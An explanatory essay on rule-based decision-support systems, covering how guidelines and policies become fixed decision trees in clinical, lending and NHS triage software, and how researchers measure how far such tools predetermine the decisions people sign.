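# Decision-support systems as fixed decision trees, and how they shape decisions that people formally take

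## Decision support, decision trees and who formally decides

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who keeps the formal authority to decide. Hospitals use such systems to check prescriptions and interpret test results, companies use them to plan production or assess loans, and public agencies use them to handle claims. Many of them lead the user through a fixed sequence of questions, branches and end points that somebody wrote before the case arose. The user answers the questions, reads the result and signs it.

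In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital doctor starts a drug order and picks the patient's diagnosis from a list on the screen. The next screen asks whether the patient's kidneys are impaired. She ticks "yes", and a reduced dose appears with a button beside it. She clicks the button, and the pharmacy prepares the drug. The hospital's records name her as the person who decided the dose, and the pharmacy would have dispensed nothing without her order. But a committee had settled, perhaps years earlier, which questions the screen would show and which dose stood at the end of each branch. The record doesn't show whether the doctor weighed that dose against what she knew of the patient or clicked because the button was there.

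The formal decision-maker is the person whose signature, order or click makes a decision valid, whether or not that person did the thinking behind it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003), a textbook chapter on medical software, describes PEIRS, a program that wrote interpretations of thyroid, blood gas, hormone and other tests for a hospital's chemical pathology department. PEIRS handled 80 to 100 reports a day, about a fifth of the department's output, with a diagnostic accuracy of about 95%. Pathologists still had to check and correct the reports. If the accuracy figure means that one report in twenty was wrong, four or five a day needed correction. A pathologist who signed every report unread would have been the formal decision-maker just as much as one who caught every error, but only the second would have been deciding in a full sense. The ward doctor who received the report was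 the formal decision-maker for the treatment, so two people could sign off decisions based on the same output.

### Support and automation

The idea of decision support comes from business schools. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) complained that computers had spread through companies for fifteen years with little effect on how managers made decisions. They explained this by the structure of problems. Following Herbert Simon, a theorist of organisations, they divided a decision into finding the problem, devising courses of action and choosing among them. A problem is fully structured when people can write a rule for each of these phases. In simple stock control, for example, when stock falls to a set level, a formula gives the quantity to reorder and the order goes out.

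In a semi-structured problem, one or two of the phases lack such a rule. Gorry and Scott Morton saw the greatest potential for interactive terminals in these problems, with the computer working through whatever people could formalise and a manager supplying the rest. They thought that where no phase has a rule, a computer can provide only data and useful ways of displaying it. In their working paper, they use the term "management decision systems". According to *Decision Systems Redux* (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019), a history of the field, the phrase "decision support system" first appeared in Gorry and Scott Morton's *Sloan Management Review* article, published the same year as the working paper.

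In this original sense, decision support was for the part of a problem that rules did not cover. Gorry and Scott Morton expected that part to shrink. Well-paid middle managers had once handled stock reordering, for example, but by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, than most of them for standard items.

Fixed-path tools fit this scheme awkwardly. Their designers have written a rule for every step of the cases they foresaw, which by the 1971 definition makes the problem structured and ready for automation, yet a person still signs off on the decision. The reason for keeping that person has to come from outside the problem's structure, such as a law that requires a human decision or a concern that the next patient is one the designers did not foresee.

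A fully automated system can use the same logic. Power and colleagues describe an automated decision system as one that selects among predefined solutions, from specified inputs, for a repetitive task such as approving loans, setting prices or trading stocks. Its output takes effect by itself, while the output of a decision-support system takes effect only when the formal decision-maker adopts it. One bank might let a set of lending rules approve applications overnight, and another might show "approve" on a loan officer's screen and wait for the officer to confirm. Some systems combine the two. Power and colleagues imagine one that is 95% automated and passes the harder cases to people, and they regard the handover as a difficult problem in itself. Their extreme example is Air France flight 447, in which the automation returned control to a crew who could not work out quickly enough what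 to do.

Medical definitions of decision support differ in emphasis. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional kind of system as one that matches a patient's characteristics to a computerised knowledge base and presents the resulting assessment or recommendation to a clinician, who decides. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition that covers any computer system designed to affect clinicians' decisions about individual patients at the moment they make them. The second definition is franker because it includes the aim of influencing decisions. That influence is not in itself a defect, since a tool that never changed a decision would have failed at its purpose. The open question is how much the clinician still decides after the system has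 influenced them.

### Three things called a decision tree

The phrase "decision tree" covers three different objects, and one clinical choice, whether to give a patient a blood transfusion, can illustrate them all.

An expert flowchart is a set of if-then rules that specialists write down. For example, a flowchart for transfusion might recommend blood if the patient's haemoglobin is below a threshold. If it is above the threshold, the flowchart recommends blood only if the patient is actively bleeding. Programmers turn each box into an "if, then, else" statement. Researchers in medical informatics also call such decision trees clinical rules or computer-interpretable guidelines. The tree contains no probabilities, and the user sees no reasons unless its developers chose to display them.

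A decision-analysis tree has branches for what the doctor might do and branches for what might turn out to be true, with a probability on every uncertain branch and a value on every end point. The analyst multiplies and adds to find the expected value of each action, and recommends the action with the highest. Suppose the doctor cannot yet tell whether the patient is bleeding internally, and that the outcomes have these invented values, where 1 is the best:

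| | Bleeding | Not bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Transfuse | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wait | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If *p* is the probability of bleeding, transfusing has an expected value of 0.95*p* + 0.97(1 − *p*), and waiting has 0.70*p* + 1.00(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.03/0.28, or about 11%, and above that transfusing has the higher expected value. If the patient strongly objects to receiving blood, and this lowers both values for transfusing by 0.10, the break-even probability rises to about 46%. A flowchart may well be based on a calculation like this, but once the result has been reduced to a threshold, the doctor using it can't see the values or change them for her patient, and can only follow the recommendation or depart from it.

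An algorithm builds a classification tree from records of past patients whose outcomes are known. It tries each available question, keeps the one that sorts the outcomes best, and repeats the search within each resulting group. A common criterion is entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, which measures how mixed a group is; *p*ᵢ is the share of cases with outcome *i*. If 50 of 100 past patients needed blood, the entropy is 1 bit. If a haemoglobin threshold divides them into two groups of 50, with 40 patients who needed blood in one and 10 in the other, the entropy within each group falls to about 0.72 bits, a reduction of 0.28. The algorithm creates the branches, but people choose the records and the outcome. If the records show who *received* blood, the tree will reproduce the habits of earlier doctors, good or bad. The textbook chapter's classic example of a program with knowledge learned from cases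 is KARDIO, which interpreted electrocardiograms.

Expert flowcharts are the main subject here, but classification trees learned from data can be used in much the same way. Data mining, the search of large data sets for patterns that nobody specified beforehand, is one source of these trees. Engineers can automatically convert a learned tree into Arden Syntax, a standard language for clinical rules. The user then follows branches that stay fixed during the case, and the screen need not show whether a committee or an algorithm drew them.

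### When the advice appears

A passive tool gives advice only when the user opens it or asks for it. One example is DXplain, a diagnostic program from Massachusetts General Hospital. A clinician enters signs, symptoms and laboratory results, and the program returns a ranked list of diagnoses. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that DXplain's database links over 4,500 clinical findings to over 2,000 diseases. Passive tools don't help clinicians who don't think to consult them, so designers have largely turned to active tools, whose messages appear unprompted.

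Simple active tools check only one or two facts at a time, so a patient with failing kidneys and a failing liver who also breaks down the antidepressant nortriptyline slowly can set off three alerts, each with different advice on the dose. People who see too many irrelevant warnings pay less attention to all of them, which clinicians call alert fatigue. Many active tools also read the patient's record in the background and display something only when a condition is met. Their if-then logic is fixed, but the user answers no questions and never walks through it.

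Tools also differ in whether they provide their output before or after the user enters a decision. An advising tool recommends a course of action beforehand, as the dosing screen in the opening example did. Older writing calls this the consulting model. A criticising tool leaves the user to make the plan, then checks it for errors and omissions. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a clinician who orders blood and receives a message that the patient's haemoglobin is above the transfusion threshold. To go ahead, the clinician must state an indication, such as active bleeding.

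The timing of a tool's output affects what anyone can later find out about who decided. A criticising tool responds after the doctor has made a choice alone, so if the software logs both the first order and the final one, a researcher can see whether the warning changed anything. An advising tool gives its recommendation first, which leaves no record of what the doctor would have done without it. If she agrees, she may have reached the same judgement independently or she may have simply complied, and telling the two apart requires an outside comparison, for instance with doctors who did not see the advice.

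Criticising tools can also put pressure on clinicians. Typing a reason takes time on a busy ward, and a clinician may drop an order to avoid it. A tool's restrictiveness (how far it limits its users' choices) and its guidance (how it sways them among the choices left open) are separate from when it comments on a decision.

### Written rules and learned models

Sutton and colleagues divide clinical systems into knowledge-based ones, which apply if-then rules written by people, and non-knowledge-based ones, which rely on machine learning or statistical pattern recognition. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating medical AI, notes that clinicians can trace the logic of rules, whereas learned models are often hard to interpret. Clinicians may not trace the rules in practice, however, since a doctor in the middle of writing a prescription sees the branch she is on and rarely the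 whole tree.

Writers do not use the labels consistently. *Designing Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS)* (2025), a systematic review, classed every system it covered as knowledge-based but listed machine learning among their reasoning methods. Some products deliberately combine rules and machine learning, such as the prescription-review system that Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) present in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*.

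Teaching texts have long held that systems built on written rules are the most common in practice. In 2003, *Clinical Decision Support Systems* described knowledge-based systems as the most common type in routine clinical use and machine learning as still largely experimental. A textbook from the late 2010s made the more specific claim that decision-tree models are the oldest kind and still the most used in clinical practice.

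Calling rule-based systems the oldest decision aids is roughly right at best, because probabilistic aids are about as old. Pharmacists had computerised checks for allergies and drug interactions in the 1960s, and MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on treating infections, used rules. But Power and colleagues describe a 1968 proposal in which people estimated how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one hypothesis over another and a computer combined the estimates using Bayes' theorem.

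Newer publications also suggest that rule-based systems are the most used, but they do not settle the question. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) states that most systems so far have been rule-based expert systems, and *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025) describes most current clinical decision support as rule-based software that displays alerts. Both statements are specialists' judgements, not counts of installed software. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues (2025) call rule-based systems one of the most mature and widely adopted applications of AI in medicine. However, they selected their 28 studies for using a rule engine, so their review cannot show how rule-based systems compare with other kinds.

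Indirect evidence comes from how slowly learned models reach patients. Developers produced hundreds of algorithms during the COVID-19 pandemic, but according to *Bridging the Gap* (2025), only a fraction entered frontline services, mostly on a small scale. Naye and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2025 and found just 11 studies that compared AI-based tools in primary care with usual care or older software. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the tool or overrode it. AI tools may still be more widely used than the few trials suggest, and *User-Oriented Requirements for Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Sepsis* (2025) treats automated image recognition as already established in radiology. Adoption may be further along in business. Power and colleagues wrote in 2019 that machine learning was the basis of many modern decision systems.

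So the claim probably held for written rules in medicine into 2025, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. It is much less certain for decision trees, because a rule need not belong to a tree. Sutton and colleagues count drug-safety software alerts among the most widespread kinds of decision support, and a basic warning that two drugs interact has one condition and one message, with no path for the user to follow.

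## How a guideline or policy becomes a fixed path on a screen

After a medical society publishes a guideline, a bank adopts a lending policy or a parliament passes a benefits law, somebody has to turn the text into a fixed path of questions, each with a limited set of answers. This requires many small decisions that the text left open, and the people who make them often didn't write it. In public agencies, this gives software designers part of the power over individual cases that officials used to hold.

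*Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2019 chapter by Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks, describes in detail how its authors build hospital drug rules in the Netherlands. One rule concerns anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, which can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. A doctor can lower that risk by adding a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid.

### From sentences to branches

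The designers first choose a source text, usually a guideline that rests on clinical trials. Guidelines are written for readers who can fill in gaps. If one advises doctors to "consider" stomach protection for older patients on long-term treatment, they know roughly what to do, but a programmer can't encode the advice until someone has decided what counts as older, what counts as long-term and what "consider" should look like on a screen.

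Even terms that look plain need an exact definition. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks give the example of diarrhoea, which could mean any watery stool or only watery stool more than three times a day. Standard medical vocabularies help hospitals use the same name for a condition, but they do not determine when a patient counts as having it.

Numerical criteria cause other problems. If the software stores age in whole years, "over 70" becomes true on a patient's 71st birthday, while "70 or older" becomes true a year earlier. On a ward for newborns, age in years is zero for every patient, so it can't distinguish between them. Any threshold also treats a gradual change in risk as a sudden one, so two patients born a week apart can get different advice.

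The designers then put the questions in order and write the end points. In the part of the Dutch stomach-protection tree that the chapter reproduces, the boxes cover whether the patient takes an anti-inflammatory drug, takes it continuously, already has a proton pump inhibitor (PPI), is over 70, and has an ulcer. Further boxes count risk factors such as heart failure and diabetes. One end point, "Start PPI!", is worded as an order, though the designers could have made it a suggestion. They also have to decide whether a nurse, a doctor or a pharmacist receives the message, how often it appears, and whether it appears unprompted.

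### An illustrative tree with three questions

Suppose a clinic adopts this much simpler tree, invented for illustration, for patients who take an anti-inflammatory drug:

1. Has the patient ever had a stomach ulcer? If yes, add stomach protection. If no, go to question 2.
2. Is the patient over 70? If no, add nothing. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Does the patient take the drug every day? If yes, add stomach protection. If no, add nothing.

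Three yes-or-no questions separate patients into at most eight kinds (2³), which the tree sorts into two outcomes. Five kinds get protection: the four with an earlier ulcer, and patients without one who are over 70 and take the drug daily. The other three get nothing extra.

A clinician who follows the tree distinguishes fewer than eight kinds of patient, because a "yes" to the first question ends the path. The tree has only four routes, and all patients with an earlier ulcer share one of them, whatever their age. If the clinic asked about age first, each kind of patient would still get the same outcome, but everyone would have to answer at least two questions.

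Now suppose the clinic lowers the age limit from 70 to 65. The table shows five invented patients.

| Patient | Earlier ulcer | Age | Daily use | Outcome with limit of 70 | Outcome with limit of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker | No | 68 | Yes | Nothing added | Protection |
| Visser | No | 68 | No | Nothing added | Nothing added |
| Smit | Yes | 68 | No | Protection | Protection |
| Mulder | No | 58 | Yes | Nothing added | Nothing added |
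| Jansen | No | 58 | Yes | Nothing added | Nothing added |

Only Bakker's outcome changes. Smit already had protection because of the ulcer, and Visser doesn't take the drug daily. The new limit matters only for patients aged 66 to 70 who have never had an ulcer and take the drug every day.

Mulder, however, also takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding more likely, and Jansen does not. The tree contains no question about blood thinners, so the two patients give the same three answers and get the same result. Changing the age limit cannot separate them. Adding a fourth question about blood thinners would, and it would split each of the eight kinds of patient in two. If the clinic decided that everyone on a blood thinner should have protection, three of the resulting 16 kinds would move from "nothing added" to "protection", bringing the number of protected kinds to 13.

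Mulder's doctor may know about the blood thinner and add the protection herself. But with no reminder on the screen, she would have to notice that a question is missing.

### Missing branches are hard to notice

People are poor at noticing such gaps, at least for a car that won't start. Engineers judge a system's safety with fault trees, diagrams that group the ways it can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that won't start and varied its structure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment again and gives its main figures.

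A group of 93 people saw the full tree, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus a category called "all other problems". A group of 29 students saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a group of 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many delays each category caused. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

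If people noticed what was missing, they would move its share into "all other problems". The researchers could calculate how large that category should then be by adding up the estimates of those who had seen the full tree. They later repeated part of the experiment with professional car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "All other problems", full tree | "All other problems", branches missing | Share if people had fully adjusted |
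|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "all other problems" in the first case and a little over a quarter in the second. They assigned most of the rest to the branches they could see. The share of failures they attributed to the battery, for instance, rose from 26% to 43% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

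Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That seems to understate the difference between them. By the same calculation, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share, against 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree, although the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust completely.

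How designers divide a tree also matters. The abstract of *Fault Trees* reports that people thought a branch was more important when it appeared as two branches, while extra detail in general had only small effects.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations for why people adjust so little: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people do not think of causes they cannot see. Ambiguity means that they are unsure which category a cause belongs to. Credibility means that they trust whoever drew the tree to have listed the important causes. That trust would be especially relevant to hospital software, since a doctor has good reason to assume that specialists chose the questions.

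The experiment is not a direct test of decision support. The participants estimated how common various faults were, but did not have to repair a car. They also had the whole tree on one page. A clinician usually sees one step at a time, which probably makes a gap harder to spot. But she also has a patient in front of her, who may mention the blood thinner.

### Connecting the rule to the record

Once the designers have agreed on the branches, a programmer writes them in a form that a computer can run. The Dutch tree uses GLIF, the Guideline Interchange Format, which represents a guideline as a flowchart of linked steps. Arden Syntax instead stores each decision in a separate module. A simplified Arden module for the three-question tree would look like this:

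```
data:
  nsaid_order := event {new order for an anti-inflammatory drug};
  ulcer := read exist {stomach ulcer in patient history};
  age := read last {age in years};
  daily := read exist {anti-inflammatory drug, daily schedule};;
evoke:
  nsaid_order;;
logic:
  if ulcer then conclude true;
  elseif age > 70 and daily then conclude true;
  else conclude false;
  endif;;
action:
  write "Add a proton pump inhibitor.";;
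```

The "data" part fetches the facts, and the "evoke" part specifies the event that starts the rule, here a new order. The "logic" part contains the tree. If it concludes "true", the computer carries out the "action" part, which displays the message. In this version, the clinician answers no questions because the facts come from the record. Designers who want a visible path can have the clinician enter each fact on the screen, or only those missing from the record.

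Each hospital has to replace the text in curly braces with a query to its own database. Because databases differ, a module that works in one hospital won't run unchanged in another. Specialists in medical informatics call this the curly braces problem.

The query can also change the meaning of a question. The question in the tree is whether the patient has ever had an ulcer, but the module checks only whether the record contains one. If a hospital abroad treated the ulcer and nobody entered it in the record, the module treats the answer as "no" when it should be "unknown". A doctor who asked the patient might get a different answer and so reach a different end point.

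The events that trigger rules cause similar trouble. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks cite an analysis by Wright and colleagues of one large collection of clinical rules, in which newly entered orders triggered 94% of the rules. But an order can mean several things. When a doctor starts a patient on the heart drug digoxin, the software should remind her to check potassium levels, monitor the drug and review interactions. If she re-enters the order only to change the time of day, the same advice is a nuisance. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks found that systems in the Netherlands still could not reliably distinguish a new treatment from an adjustment, and that experts often disagreed about the definitions.

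Hospitals could save much of this work by sharing finished rules, but the two authors reported in 2019 that none of the standards for sharing them, including Arden Syntax and GLIF, had really come into use in clinical practice. They describe a project to write rules that would work across institutions, using software that could connect to local databases without changing the rules. Even when the participants agreed on a rule's content, they always had to adapt it locally before its alerts were specific enough.

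### Testing and updating

Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks test a new rule in stages. They first run it on old patient records and check the results with a team of experts. They require more than 90% of its alerts to be correct (the positive predictive value) and the rule to be right for more than 95% of the patients for whom it produces no alert (the negative predictive value).

A rule can meet both of these targets and still miss many patients who need stomach protection. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients need it, and that a rule produces 60 alerts, 55 of them correct. Its positive predictive value is about 92%. Of the 940 patients without an alert, 895 don't need protection, so its negative predictive value is about 95%. But the rule misses 45 of the 100 patients who need protection. To detect these misses, the testers would also have to calculate the rule's sensitivity, the share of patients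 in need whom it identifies.

In the next stage, the experts judge whether technically correct alerts are also useful. The team revises the rule and runs it again on the same past records. This makes versions easy to compare, but it may make the final one look better than it is, since the team has adjusted the rule to fit those patients.

The team then connects the rule to live records and gives a small group of users access, usually for about two months. Afterwards, the team calculates the positive predictive value again. That figure depends only on the alerts that appeared, so a patient like Mulder, who triggers no alert, cannot lower it.

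The last stage is maintenance, which continues for as long as the system is in use. Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks found that every one of their rules needed unforeseen changes after it was introduced. A new edition of the guideline or an update to the hospital's software can make a rule out of date. Until somebody updates the rule, users keep following the old path.

### When separate rules conflict

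A rule can pass all these tests and still lead to bad advice when combined with others. The nortriptyline patient sets off one alert for failing kidneys, one for a failing liver and one for a less active enzyme, and each may be correct for someone who has only that problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kidney rule recommends 75% of the usual dose, the liver rule 50% and the enzyme rule 60%. The doctor could use the lowest figure, or multiply all three to get 22.5%. Multiplying assumes that the three problems reduce the body's ability to clear the drug independently, but they don't, because much of the activity of the enzyme, CYP2D6, takes place in the liver. Multiplying could therefore count part of the same problem twice.

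Wasylewicz and Scheepers-Hoeks want designers to combine such rules so that the clinician receives one correct piece of advice. That would also reduce alert fatigue, because there would be fewer messages. But combining the rules takes a lot of work. Three conditions can occur in eight combinations, and ten conditions in 1,024. Even with three, the patient has at least two problems at once in four of the combinations. Somebody has to decide on a dose for each of those four, often with little evidence, since guidelines tend to cover one problem at a time.

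Lenders face the same difficulty with loan applications. Many of them use a business-rules system, software that keeps a company's decision rules apart from its other programs so that staff can change a rule without rewriting everything around it. The authors of the rules often set them out in a table, as in this invented example:

| Row | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant missed a payment in the past 12 months | Refer to a loan officer |
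| 2 | Repayments would exceed 35% of income | Decline |
| 3 | Any other application | Approve |

An applicant who missed a payment and whose repayments would take 40% of her income matches rows 1 and 2. If the software stops at the first match, a loan officer looks at her case. If somebody swaps the two rows, the software declines her, although no condition or threshold has changed. Decision Model and Notation, an open standard for such tables, has the table's author specify what happens when several rows match. The author can choose the first match, rank the results, collect them all or forbid overlaps. This lets the author see the conflict, but the loan officer may see only the result.

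The bank's website or branch software sends the applicant's details to the rules system and gets a result. Lenders can test a new rule on a share of incoming applications before they adopt it for everyone. Old records are less useful for testing a new rule in a bank than in a hospital. If the bank has always declined people whose repayments would exceed 35% of income, it has no record of how many of them would have repaid, so it can't use its own history to check whether 40% would have been a safe limit.

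### Telephone triage in England

NHS Pathways uses the same kind of logic on a national scale. It is the software behind NHS 111, the telephone line for urgent medical problems in England. Health Advisors, who have special training but are not clinicians, answer the calls and read the questions aloud.

NHS Pathways has been in use since 2005 and now serves all of NHS 111 and half of England's ambulance services, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* puts the volume at over 15 million calls a year. NHS England's *NHS Pathways* says emergency departments can also use the system to help manage patients who arrive in person.

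Health Advisors across the country work from paths that NHS England maintains centrally and updates about every three months. Its *NHS Pathways system update* (2025) covers a release of 22 December. NHS England issued another on 30 March 2026, and a further *NHS Pathways system update* (2026) covers one on 29 June. It revises the content in response to new clinical evidence, requests for changes and feedback from the services that use the system.

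NHS England is also introducing a separate triage tool, which it describes as AI, in the NHS App. Patients use it themselves to find out whether to go to a family doctor, a pharmacy, an emergency department or another service. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all app users by April 2028, according to the announcement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, as any branching tree does, so we can't tell from this alone whether someone wrote the paths in advance. A trial at one practice in Sussex cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, but that figure doesn't measure whether patients reached the right service.

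During a telephone call, the software leads the Health Advisor through a series of linked algorithms. NHS England's *How it works* explains that questions about life-threatening problems come early and questions about less urgent symptoms follow. This order keeps a caller who may be having a heart attack from having to answer questions about a rash first. The paths follow symptoms and do not aim at a diagnosis. Each ends with the level of care the caller should receive and how soon, such as an ambulance at once or an appointment within a certain number of hours.

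The advisor has to turn what the caller tells her into one of the available answers, but she does not need to know why a particular set of answers leads to an ambulance. Suppose a caller says he feels "a bit tight round the ribs" after moving furniture, and the question on the screen is whether he has chest pain. The answer she chooses may determine whether an ambulance sets out. If she is unsure, she can ask a clinician, who can advise her or take over the call.

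## What it means for a tool to predetermine a decision

A tool predetermines a decision to the degree that the decision would have followed the tool's output, whatever that output was. The test for a single case is whether the person who signs would have decided differently if the screen had shown a different recommendation for the same patient, claimant or caller. Suppose a doctor orders a reduced dose because the screen recommends it, and would have ordered the full dose if the screen had recommended that. Her decision depended on the screen, while that of a colleague who would have ordered the reduced dose either way did not, even though both leave identical records.

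Political scientists ran into this problem when they tried to measure power. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and silently commanding all drivers to drive on the right. They all do, but nobody would say he had power over them. He proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, a later comparison of such definitions, expresses his measure as a difference between two probabilities. The same approach works for decision tools.

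### Changing the output at random

Nobody can watch the same person decide the same case twice with a fresh mind. Researchers can instead let chance choose the tool's output across many cases or many people, and then calculate:

P(decision is *d*, given that the tool recommends *d*) − P(decision is *d*, given that the tool recommends something else)

Suppose 100 doctors read the same patient's file. The screen recommends a reduced dose to 50 of them, and 45 order it. It recommends the full dose to the other 50, and 10 of them order the reduced dose anyway. The share of doctors ordering the reduced dose is 0.90 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, a difference of 0.70.

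The output has to be random because an accurate tool and a competent doctor will often agree even if the tool has no influence on the doctor. Imagine 1,000 patients, half of whom need a transfusion. The tool is right for 90% of the patients in each half, and so is a doctor who never looks at it, and their mistakes are unrelated. She will transfuse 82% of the patients for whom the tool recommends blood and 18% of the others. The formula gives 0.64 for these records, although the tool had no influence. If a coin flip had determined the output, she would have transfused about half of each group, and the difference would have been close to zero.

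*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) classifies people by what they would decide in a given case under each possible recommendation. Someone who would decide the same way regardless ignores the tool, someone who would always adopt its recommendation complies, and someone who would always do the opposite defies it. People who ignore the tool add equally to both probabilities in the formula and cancel out, so the formula gives the share who comply minus the share who defy. The paper assumes that no one defies the tool, on the grounds that defiance rarely makes sense unless the tool is badly designed. Under that assumption, the formula gives the share who comply, which is predetermination as defined above.

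They also describe people who decide one way when no recommendation appears and the other way when any recommendation does. For example, a doctor might take every alert as a sign that a case is tricky and call a specialist, whatever the alert advises. The formula doesn't measure this effect, because it only compares one recommendation with another.

Hospitals can't choose real patients' doses at random, so experiments of this kind mostly have to use written or simulated cases. Randomizing the output also makes a good tool inaccurate, and people may notice. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), over 400 people played an online game in which they drilled for oil with the help of tools of varying accuracy, and they followed the more accurate tools more closely. They would probably have stopped following random advice, so an experiment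 that used it would have understated their dependence on a good tool. People don't always adjust, however. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants who did not know how accurate their AI adviser was switched to its answer about equally often whether it was good or bad.

Field experiments usually vary whether people receive a tool's output, rather than what the output is. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), for example, proposes a method for studying pretrial detention decisions that randomizes whether the judge receives a risk assessment. This measures the effect of providing the tool. If the assessments match what the judges already think, providing them will change nothing, even if the judges would have followed completely different ones. The way researchers distribute cases can also make a tool's effect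 look smaller than it is, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), because a judge's response to one case may depend on the others she handles.

### A reviewer who agrees in 950 cases out of 1,000

Suppose a tool recommends approving or refusing insurance claims, and a reviewer signs each decision. In 1,000 cases, she ends in agreement with the tool in 950. If she would have agreed in the same 950 without seeing its output, the tool changed nothing. If she would have agreed in only 700, it turned 250 of her 300 disagreements into agreements:

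(0.95 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 83%

The agreement rate is 95% in both situations, so an employer or a court can't use it to tell which one they are dealing with. They need an estimate of what the reviewer would have done without the tool.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer never moved away from a recommendation she would have reached on her own. Suppose that she did so in 20 of the 700 cases because she distrusted the tool. Only 680 of the original agreements remain, so she must have switched in 270 of the 300 disagreements to reach 950. The true rate is then 90%, which is higher than the formula gives.

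*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation for studies in which one group saw an AI's advice and another did not. It sets the rate of acceptance to zero wherever the group with advice agreed with the AI less than the other group did. This is a reasonable way to treat rejected advice, but it can raise the average, because chance differences count in full when they increase agreement with the AI and as zero when they reduce it.

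The 83% also describes only the 300 disagreements. In the other 700 cases the tool recommended what the reviewer would have done without it, and the comparison doesn't show whether she would have resisted a different recommendation. If she would have resisted in all 700, her decision depended on the tool in 250 of the 1,000 cases, or 25%. If she would have followed any recommendation in those 700, the figure is 95%. The overall figure is 83% only if she would have followed a recommendation she disagreed with equally often in both groups. She may well have been surer of her judgement in the 700 cases, where the tool's recommendation matched it, and that would put the figure below 83%. Only an experiment that changes the tool's recommendations can narrow the range.

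### What the usual measures miss

Researchers and managers rarely have such an experiment and use simpler measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Value for the reviewer who would have agreed in 700 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Decisions that depart from the tool ÷ all decisions | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| Switch fraction | Initial disagreements that end in agreement ÷ all initial disagreements | 250/300 = 83% |
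| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Only for numerical decisions |
| Rate of following wrong advice | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | Requires the correct answers |

The override rate is the easiest measure to obtain, because most software logs it. It equals 100% minus the agreement rate, so it has the same weakness. It can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool's quality. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposal for monitoring AI systems through experts' responses to them, warns that experts may override more often in high-stakes cases because they examine them more closely.

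The switch fraction is a closer measure of dependence because it leaves out cases where the person and the tool agreed from the start. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance this way and points out that it has no meaning where the two already agree. The choice of denominator makes a large difference. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That would be 70% of disagreements if they had initially disagreed with the algorithm in 10% of cases, but only 14% if they had disagreed in half.

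In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They then switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. If nobody who already agreed changed their mind, the final agreement rate was roughly three quarters, while the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which people adopted the AI's answer, was under 30%. The two measures also differed in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisers. On one task, when the advisers all gave the same answer, the agreement rate was 91% and the switch fraction was 56%.

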